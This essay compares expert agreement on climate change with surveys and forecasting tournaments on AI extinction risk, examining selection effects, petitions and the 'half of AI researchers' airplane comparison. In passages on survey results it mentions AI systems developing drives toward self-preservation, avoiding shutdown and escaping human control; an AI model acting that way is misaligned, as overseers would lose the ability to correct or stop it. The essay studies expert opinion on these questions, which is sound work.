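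The main criticism came from the economist Tol (2014), who objected in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* that most of the papers were not about the causes of warming. Someone who studies carbon taxes relies on colleagues' conclusions about the cause, so agreement in such papers reflects confidence in a much narrower literature. Tol also suspected a selection effect, since people who doubt that humans are warming the planet are less likely to study the impacts or the remedies. He estimated agreement at about 93% among papers on methods and past climates, and at 91% for the whole sample after correcting for rating errors.

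That last estimate does not hold up, because Tol assumed that errors moved abstracts between categories in the same way whatever their original rating. This turned about 300 "no position" abstracts into rejections. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* that adding these nearly quadrupled the number of rejections that the raters had recorded at any stage. When raters disagreed about a "no position" abstract, it ended up as a rejection only 1.8% of the time. Using the observed pattern of corrections, Cook and colleagues again got 97%, give or take one point.

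The reply does not fully answer Tol's point about relevance. In Goldman's terms, a tax economist who accepts that humans are causing global warming is mostly following other people, and a thousand papers by such economists add little evidence for the claim. The count therefore measures how widely researchers accept the claim better than it measures how strongly their agreement supports it. But Tol did not dispute the consensus itself, and wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

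Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the 2013 study for papers added to a research database between 2012 and November 2020. They found 88,125 papers, drew 3,000 at random and discarded 282 that were not climate science. Of the remaining 2,718, four rejected the view that humans are causing climate change, so they put the consensus at 99.85%. This figure counts papers that took no position on the cause as agreeing. Excluding those papers, as the 2013 study did, leaves 849 papers and a consensus of 99.53%.

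They argued that researchers who doubted the human cause would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of climate impacts without raising the question. That is plausible for papers on impacts, but less so for a paper on measuring the thickness of polar ice, whose author has no reason to discuss causes. Their second search is more persuasive because they looked specifically for dissent. They identified words that were common in earlier sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and used them to rank all 88,125 papers by how likely they were to be sceptical. They then rated the top 1,000 and found that only 28 were sceptical.

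### From Arrhenius to "unequivocal"

In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. For decades most scientists who considered the idea rejected it. Many believed that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the heat radiation it could, and that the oceans would take up most of what people emitted. Nobody had a reliable record of whether the gas was accumulating until Charles David Keeling began measuring it at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. Within a few years his measurements showed that the concentration was rising. It was about 315 parts per million when he started and about 415 by the early 2020s.

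It was still unclear how much warming would follow. In 1978 the US National Defense University reported the views of 24 experts on the climate up to 2000. Most expected some warming, but in their combined forecast the probability of cooling was 35%, well short of the unanimous prediction of an ice age that people now sometimes attribute to the 1970s.

A year later a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, reviewed the available climate models. It estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would bring about 3°C of warming, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The IPCC still gave the resulting range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, as likely in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. Scientists thus agreed for decades on the direction of the effect, while the top of the likely range for its size remained three times the bottom.

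In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC. Its authors assess published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Because this process is designed to produce an agreed text, it could in principle lead to what Miller calls a non-cognitive consensus, as happened with the 1956 radiation report. The counts of papers and the surveys help rule this out because they come from outside the IPCC process and show that its conclusions match what scientists publish and think.

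The IPCC gradually strengthened its wording on the human influence on climate. In 1990 it thought natural variability might still explain the observed warming, and it did not expect unequivocal detection of the human effect for at least a decade. In 1995 it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, describes this as a conclusion that there was strong evidence of a human effect. In 2001 the IPCC made the stronger claim that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66%. By 2013 it judged human influence extremely likely, meaning at least 95%, to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The 2021 report, as Lynas and colleagues quote it, calls it "unequivocal that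 human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land".

Better evidence accounts for much of this change. Temperature records grew longer, and scientists could compare the pattern of warming with what each possible cause would produce. A brighter sun would warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Measurements showed that the stratosphere was cooling. Tests like this make agreement on a false claim less likely, because the measurements could have contradicted the theory.

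Surveys from the early 1990s show that scientists had partly reached agreement. In 1990 researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,500 people on the attendance lists of climate conferences, and 331 replied. Only 1.9% expected the planet to cool over the next century. They differed much more about the amount of warming. About 30% gave less than even odds that it would reach 2°C, while almost 40% thought this at least 75% likely. In 1991 Gallup asked 400 members of two American scientific societies whether human-induced greenhouse warming was already occurring, and 66% said yes. The figure was almost the same, 67%, among those doing research on global warming. When other researchers put the same question to members of the same societies in 2007, 84% said yes.

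How long all this took depends on the starting point and on which claim counts as the finish.

| Starting point | Years until the IPCC found a discernible human influence (1995) | Years until it judged humans the likely main cause (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius's estimate, 1896 | 99 | 105 |
| Keeling's first measurements at Mauna Loa, 1958 | 37 | 43 |
| Charney report, 1979 | 16 | 22 |
| Founding of the IPCC, 1988 | 7 | 13 |

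Other dates for the climate consensus are also defensible. The Planned Obsolescence essay's figure of about eighty years after Arrhenius puts it in the late 1970s, when experts broadly agreed on what carbon dioxide would do but could not yet detect the effect. A study of citation patterns among 9,432 papers puts it in the early 1990s. Anyone who argues that AI researchers should have agreed by now, because climate scientists did, needs to specify the start and end dates they are using for climate science.

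### Damage and policy

People often cite the agreement on the cause of warming as support for claims it doesn't cover. Lynas and colleagues end their paper by saying it helps confirm there is "no remaining scientific uncertainty about the urgency and gravity of this task", meaning cutting emissions. But they rated abstracts for what these implied about the cause of warming, not about urgency or gravity. A paper could count as an endorsement whether its author expected mild harm or disaster.

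Researchers agree much less about how bad the damage will be. Some economists use models that add up the effects on farming, flooding, health and other sectors, and estimate that 4°C of warming would do damage equivalent to losing about 5% of the world's economic output. Others look at how output has varied with climate, and some of their studies put the loss at around 25%. Both approaches leave out important effects. The sector models, for instance, omit tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Experts also disagree strongly about how much climate change will add to civil conflict, although they generally agree that it has mattered less so far than poverty and weak government.

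Scientists surveyed by a research centre in 1991 agreed more about warming than about the damage it would do. Of the 118 ocean and atmospheric scientists who replied, 73 agreed that there was little doubt among scientists that temperatures would rise, but only 58 agreed that the scientific community expected the effects to be substantial. The response rate was about 3%, so these results are weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

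The right policy is a separate question because it also depends on values, such as how much weight to give people who will live a century from now. Suppose emissions today will cause a billion dollars of damage in 100 years. Preventing that damage is worth up to $370 million now at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only $7.6 million at 5%. Two economists could agree on how much warming and flooding to expect and still differ by a factor of almost fifty on how much to spend. In 2004, Oreskes described the consensus on the cause of climate change as settled and the question of what to do as still open.

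### Whether climate change could end humanity

The studies behind the 97% figure did not examine whether climate change could cause human extinction. Two works from 2022 treat the subject very differently.

John Halstead wrote a report on climate change as part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about our obligations to future generations. He concluded that the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming was extremely small, and he could not build a plausible model that put it above 1 in 100,000. His argument starts from emissions. Under the policies of the time, he expected about 2.7°C of warming, with about a 5% chance of reaching 4°C. If people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover, he expected about 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

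He then asked whether such warming could make the Earth uninhabitable. Models suggest that a runaway greenhouse effect would need carbon dioxide concentrations above 3,000 parts per million, which he thought the available fuel could not produce. The planet has also been as much as 17°C warmer than today without setting off feedbacks that would end all life. His best guess for the risk from indirect routes, especially a war between major powers, was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He considered these numbers rough because hardly anyone had studied the question.

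In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, including extinction. They pointed out that warming above 3°C had received little study relative to its likelihood. They were most concerned about combinations of harms, such as crop failures that lead to conflict and leave states less able to cope with the next disaster. They also noted that climate change had played a part in each of the five great mass extinctions. Halstead replies that high temperatures and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster in the past 145 million years, and that the earlier link with mass extinctions may have depended on how the continents and ecosystems were then arranged.

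Kemp and his colleagues did not estimate the probability of extinction, so the two works do not contradict each other outright. They differ mainly on what to conclude when nobody can describe a likely path to extinction. Halstead takes the lack of such a path as good evidence that the risk is tiny. Kemp and his colleagues think it may only show that few people have looked, since the dangerous paths involve politics and war, which climate models do not cover.

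Halstead's argument is strong against particular mechanisms such as a runaway greenhouse effect. His low estimate of the total risk is harder to accept, because it must also allow for mistakes in the analysis. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis misses something important, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, this alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess for the indirect risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times that best guess, although both men come from the same movement and rank the risk from AI well above that from climate change.

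In 2024 the *Guardian* asked senior IPCC authors how much warming they expected this century, and 380 replied. Almost four in five expected at least 2.5°C, and almost half expected at least 3°C. Many feared famine, conflict and mass migration. Someone can expect all this and still think extinction very unlikely, so the survey does not settle the disagreement between Halstead and Kemp.

### Comparing claims of the same kind

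Someone who sets the 97% beside a survey of AI researchers on extinction changes two things at once, the field and the kind of claim. The gap between the two levels of agreement then has two parts:

(agreement on the cause of warming − agreement on climate extinction) + (agreement on climate extinction − agreement on AI extinction)

The first part of the gap compares two claims within climate research, and only the second compares climate research with AI research. People who argue that AI researchers deserve less trust because they agree less usually cite the whole gap, but their argument has to rely on the second part.

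A fairer comparison would match the claims by kind.

| Kind of claim | In climate research | A counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of a present change | Human activity is the main cause of recent warming | More computing power and data are a main cause of recent gains in AI abilities |
| Size of future harm | 4°C of warming would cost a given share of world output | AI will cost a given number of jobs by a given year |
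| Policy | Governments should tax carbon at a given rate | Governments should limit the training of the largest AI systems |
| Extinction | Climate change could end humanity | Advanced AI could end humanity |

Climate researchers agree very strongly on the first claim, but their agreement on the others is weak. Few people conclude from the dispute between Halstead and Kemp that climate science is not a serious field. Likewise, disagreement about extinction from AI does not show that AI research is less reliable than climate science, and may only show that extinction is a hard subject in any field.

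Matching the claims does not automatically favour those who warn about AI. Halstead and Kemp accept the same basic physics and similar estimates of how warming responds to emissions, so it is fairly easy to identify where they disagree. A critic could argue that AI researchers lack such a shared base, for instance because they disagree about whether a highly capable system would pursue its own goals. This would be a relevant difference between the fields, but the critic would need evidence of what AI researchers think about that narrower question to establish it. Mismatched claims can also mislead in the other direction, when activists cite the 97% as though it showed that scientists expect climate change to end humanity.

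A claim by the journalist Kelsey Piper in Vox comes closer to a fair comparison because it concerns extinction from both AI and climate change. She wrote that most AI experts think AI poses a much larger risk of total human extinction than climate change does. Her reason was that people who analyse existential risks consider extinction from climate change unlikely. When a writer on the EA Forum repeated the claim, a reader doubted it unless "AI expert" was defined very narrowly. The writer followed Piper's link to a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, but the paper appeared only to summarise various risks, and the writer could not tell where Piper got "most".

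The doubt seems justified, because Piper's reason concerns a different group. Analysts of existential risk may well think climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, but AI researchers may not share that view. An AI researcher who gives a 5% chance to extinction from AI might give 10% to extinction from climate change, having never studied it. Supporting the claim as written would require surveying AI researchers about both risks and counting how many rate the risk from AI higher. Even then, their opinion about climate change would not be an expert one.

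A more defensible comparison takes each estimate from people who have studied that risk. Halstead's report cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers whose median answers, as he reads them, imply about a 4% chance of extinction from AI this century. That is 4,000 times his upper limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk from the direct effects of climate change. The size of this ratio deserves little weight, because the first number summarises the opinions of hundreds of people and the second comes from a single researcher's models. The order of the two risks is better supported, because AI would still rank higher if Halstead's climate figure were a thousand times too low. But that order depends on whether AI researchers are good judges of what their technology will do.

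## Who counts as an expert on a risk

Counting expert opinion requires first deciding whom to count. For the cause of global warming, this is fairly easy, because some scientists study that question directly and anyone can find them by their publications. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, large majorities of both Earth scientists in general and active climate researchers saw a significant human influence. Only an odd choice of experts, such as economic geologists alone, would have produced a minority.

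No single group studies the process by which AI might end humanity. Judging that risk requires a view on how quickly AI will improve, what goals advanced systems will have, how governments will react, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. A machine learning researcher has training relevant to the first two questions but may know less about the others than a historian or a specialist in pandemics.

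### Builders and forecasters

In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded much of the research on the question. He put the probability of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He based these estimates on a survey of AI researchers, as well as comparisons between AI models and brains, work on economic growth, and a study of past predictions about AI.

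He objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared asking people who build ever more powerful models to predict when transformative AI will come to asking solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies know part of the answer, but forecasting is a different activity from building.

The comparison works well for emissions. An oil engineer may know what extracting a barrel will cost in ten years, but how much oil people burn also depends on taxes, economic growth and the price of alternatives. AI researchers are in a similar position if the arrival of transformative AI depends on investment and regulation as well as technical progress.

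Karnofsky's comparison of AI researchers with oil engineers is weaker when the risk is climate change itself, because AI researchers build the systems that people fear and so know the hazard directly, whereas oil engineers do not work on the atmosphere. Asking AI researchers whether a model will follow instructions is more like asking reactor engineers about faults in reactors. Also, someone who distrusts an oil company's climate forecast can turn to a climatologist, but Karnofsky says that AI forecasting has no established field. His comparison is therefore a good reason to consult other people in addition to AI researchers, but not instead of them.

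Karnofsky also doubts that forecasting AI is a natural subject for an academic field. He thinks it has more in common with the website FiveThirtyEight's election model, which predicted who would win, than with political science, which studies how governments and voters interact. Similarly, he says it is closer to financial trading than to academic economics.

This seems to describe the task correctly, since an AI forecaster has to combine many kinds of evidence into a probability for one outcome. But he concedes in a footnote that climate science is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting, so a field can do both research and forecasting. The comparison also leaves out why people trust election models, which is that modellers can test their methods on past elections and find out on election night how they did. Traders get feedback even faster. Nobody has had such feedback on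 forecasts of transformative AI, so the comparison describes the kind of work involved but doesn't show that anyone does it well.

Both comparisons are about when powerful AI will arrive, and being good at predicting that doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging whether it will be dangerous.

The best evidence for listening to specialists in AI comes from a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

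Four of the questions concerned progress in AI. Three asked about scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and the fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Averaged over the four questions, the experts gave what happened a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

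The same rapid progress probably lay behind all four results, so it is safer to treat them as a single test, which favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk. Specialists may therefore be better judges of what AI will soon be able to do, but we can't yet tell from this whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

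### How the answer moves with the group

Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives a median of 3% for 29 AI experts and 0.38% for 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

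The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, and hardly changed each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These proponents also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Karger and his colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. But the first finding has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks only much more advanced AI will be dangerous *should* make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

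The institute could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so it rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24%, though that was only five people. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts at this mainly by predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may only show that they belong to a small circle that has often discussed forecasts.

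A second project examined the disagreement more closely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, debated and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

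Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

A third group gave an even higher figure. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders in AI safety and related work who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so it covered every cause, and it included outcomes that people survive. One respondent put extinction below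 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
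| 11 concerned experts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest, but the surveys differ in their events and dates as well as in the people who answered. Comparing groups that answered the same question removes the differences in event and date. In the tournament, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the 2023 project the ratio was about 170, but the institute had chosen people for their opposing views, so this ratio mostly reflects its recruiting. For the same reason, the project's 20% and 0.12% don't represent the opinions of AI experts and forecasters in general.

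80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from a careers advice charity, lists the tournament's 3% and 0.38% beside a figure of 30% for sceptics without explaining that the 30% came from the later project. In that project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the 22 participants a different question, about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would do great harm and whether humanity would survive it.

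Disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

The format of a question can also affect the answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

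Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that views on AI risk differed between groups of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. One statement in the survey was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57.

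The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement, but safety researchers made up only 9% of it, about ten people at most. If the sample had been half safety researchers and half academics, the average would have been about 2.4, and the headline would have been that AI experts reject the statement.

### Selection or learning

Safety researchers might worry more than other AI researchers because they have learned something the others have not. They might also have chosen the field because they were already worried, which would be a selection effect. Philosophy has a well-studied case of the same problem.

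In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 69.5% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The blog essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that the specialists are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments for God in the greatest depth. It accepts that the objection that religious people are more likely to choose the subject has some merit, but points out that selection may also affect philosophy as a whole, if religious students find it hostile and leave.

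In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked 139 philosophers of religion how they had come to the field and whether their beliefs had changed. About 61% were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers in earlier surveys. Asked why they had specialised, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience.

Persuasion cannot explain most of the difference, because most of the theists already believed in God when they started out. If only 15% of these specialists had believed at first, as among other philosophers, nearly half of them would have had to convert for the figure to reach 61%. Only 13 of the 139 reported moving from atheism or agnosticism to religious belief, and 17 had moved the other way.

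The changes of mind are harder to interpret, because the subject seems to weaken faith if people are grouped by their current views, but to favour theism if they are grouped by their original ones. De Cruz found that 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers, but only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. If nobody else in these groups had changed sides, 86 people started as believers and 14% of them lost their belief, while 32 started without belief and 34% of them gained it.

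Neither calculation shows which arguments are better. Someone who converts to theism gains a reason to specialise in the philosophy of religion, and someone who loses faith may leave, so selection also affects the changes of belief. People may also misremember why they changed their minds. All this means that most specialists would probably believe in God whether or not the arguments were good. Their belief is therefore weak evidence about the arguments, though that doesn't make theism false.

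There are signs of similar selection among people who study AI risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted by a reader under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruists had been discussing extinction from AI for years, so many of the experts probably knew the arguments, and perhaps accepted them, before they became experts. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This is a guess, since the institute did not test their personalities.

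Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Specialist knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain this, but a general tendency to see the world as fragile would. That tendency could also lead someone to work on AI safety.

AI developers may be self-selected in the opposite direction from safety researchers. A person who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, while someone who sees it as a useful tool does not. Some worried people do join AI companies, hoping to make the technology safer, so the overall effect is uncertain. But self-selection is a concern for both groups, even before considering anyone's financial interests.

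Field's evidence on familiarity seems at first to suggest that learning about AI safety makes people take the risks more seriously. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

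Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety, just as religious people are more likely to read arguments for God. And the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could argue by the same reasoning that concern comes from not knowing how AI works.

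A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

An experiment can help separate the two explanations, because the participants do not choose what they read. Field randomly gave each person one of four texts. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people got far enough to be counted. Reading a short passage is also very different from studying a subject for years.

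The 2023 project was a stronger test, since the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast barely changed, which is some evidence that studying the case for concern is not enough to make people concerned. But the Forecasting Research Institute had picked people with firm opinions, who are the least likely to change their minds. It also found that, for both groups, whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be one of the most informative signs for updating their own view. That could be sensible if the peers had seen new evidence, but it also means that counting the members overstates the number of independent opinions.

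Environmental concern might likewise lead people into climate science. In the 1991 Gallup survey, however, those who did research on global warming were hardly more likely than the whole sample to think that human-induced warming was already occurring. If convinced people had been choosing the field in large numbers, the researchers should have been much more likely to think so. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, published in 2009, the share who saw a human role in warming was about 15 points higher among active climate researchers than among Earth scientists in general. The surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, but if the specialists were learning from the measurements, one would expect a gap to open as the measurements accumulated.

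For AI, someone could collect better evidence by asking new doctoral students in AI safety and in other branches of AI to estimate the risk, then asking them again five years later. The second survey should include those who had left. If the safety students started out no more worried than the others but became much more worried, that would suggest they had learned something, though perhaps from their colleagues' opinions and not from evidence about AI. If they were already more worried at the start, their later agreement would add little evidence about the risk.

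### What signatures can show

A petition is even more selective, because only people who agree with it sign. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began circulating a petition that urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Anyone with a degree in a scientific subject, including engineering or medicine, could sign. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signers.

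The number of signers is hard to interpret because we don't know how many people saw the petition and declined to sign. If ten million Americans had a suitable degree, the signers were 0.3% of them. The petition was also narrower than people often assume. It denied that there was convincing evidence of *catastrophic* heating, so someone could have signed it while accepting that humans cause most of the warming.

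The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio both signed it, so its best-known signatories had much more relevant expertise than most of those on the Oregon Petition. But its list of signatures, like the petition's, leaves out the experts who read the text and disagreed.

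Like the open letters that Yampolskiy cited, the statement gives no probability, so people who think a catastrophe unlikely can also sign it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the tournament, superforecasters whose median was below 1% still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. Such people could support the statement while disagreeing with most AI safety researchers about how likely a catastrophe is.

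Field's survey suggests that this combination is fairly common. In it, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Those people could have been counted as worried or as sceptical, depending on which statement they were asked to sign in an open letter.

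Signatures can still disprove the claim that nobody in a group holds a view. Hinton's and Bengio's show that some leading AI researchers take extinction seriously, and those of the 39 climatologists show that some climatologists dissented about catastrophic warming. To find out how common either view is, a researcher has to choose whom to ask before knowing what they think, and then report how many did not reply.

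## Survey figures and the airplane comparison

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. They wrote that half of the AI researchers in a recent survey had given humanity odds at least that bad. The comparison soon spread through talks, podcasts and magazines.

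Unlike most comparisons with climate science, this one does not need the experts to agree. If half the engineers say 10% and the other half say zero, a passenger who can't tell which half is right should still put the chance of a crash at about 5%, which is far too high for a flight. The argument does need four other premises:

1. Nobody should board a plane if half its engineers put the chance of a fatal crash at 10% or more.
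2. Half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more.
3. AI researchers can judge the danger of AI about as well as engineers can judge the danger of their plane.
4. Developing advanced AI is like boarding, in that people could stay safely on the ground instead.

Therefore people should not go on developing advanced AI, at least until the researchers' estimates fall.

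### The 2022 survey and its critics

The figure for AI researchers came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed them four times since 2016. In 2022 it contacted 4,271 people who had published at two machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Of these, 162 answered the question behind the comparison, which was what probability they put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of them (81) said 10% or more.

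The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Sundin (2023) each published a fact-check of the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* divided 162 by 4,271 and objected that the question's response rate was only 4%. He also pointed out that Harari had described the respondents as over 700 top academics, although most of the 738 never answered this question and all they had in common was a paper at one of the two conferences.

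In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She explained that AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random subset of respondents so it can ask more questions in total. Few people skip the questions they see. In the very similar 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

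Grace is right that 4% is not a response rate. Asking the question of a random subgroup makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the share of all 738 respondents who would have said 10% or more was probably between 42% and 58%.

Sundin's complaint about the choice of question is stronger. Campaigners quoted the higher figure, which came from the question about loss of control. AI Impacts asked another 149 people about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5%. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The difference must come from chance or from the wording.

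A low response rate would matter more if people who fear AI were more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts tries to avoid self-selection by writing to every author it can reach at leading conferences and journals, paying respondents, and describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress.

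Suppose researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest. If half the replies gave such an answer, the true share among all those invited would be a third. Even with a moderate bias like this, few passengers would board a plane that a third of its engineers thought this dangerous.

Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. In 2023, people who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, so worried enthusiasts did not produce the median. But this defence of the survey weakens the airplane comparison, which relies on the engineers' expertise. People who have barely considered a question are not much of an authority on it, even if they work in the field. Respondents who had thought about the subject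 a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, although some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

### What researchers said later

The much larger 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question, so "half" was the top of the range.

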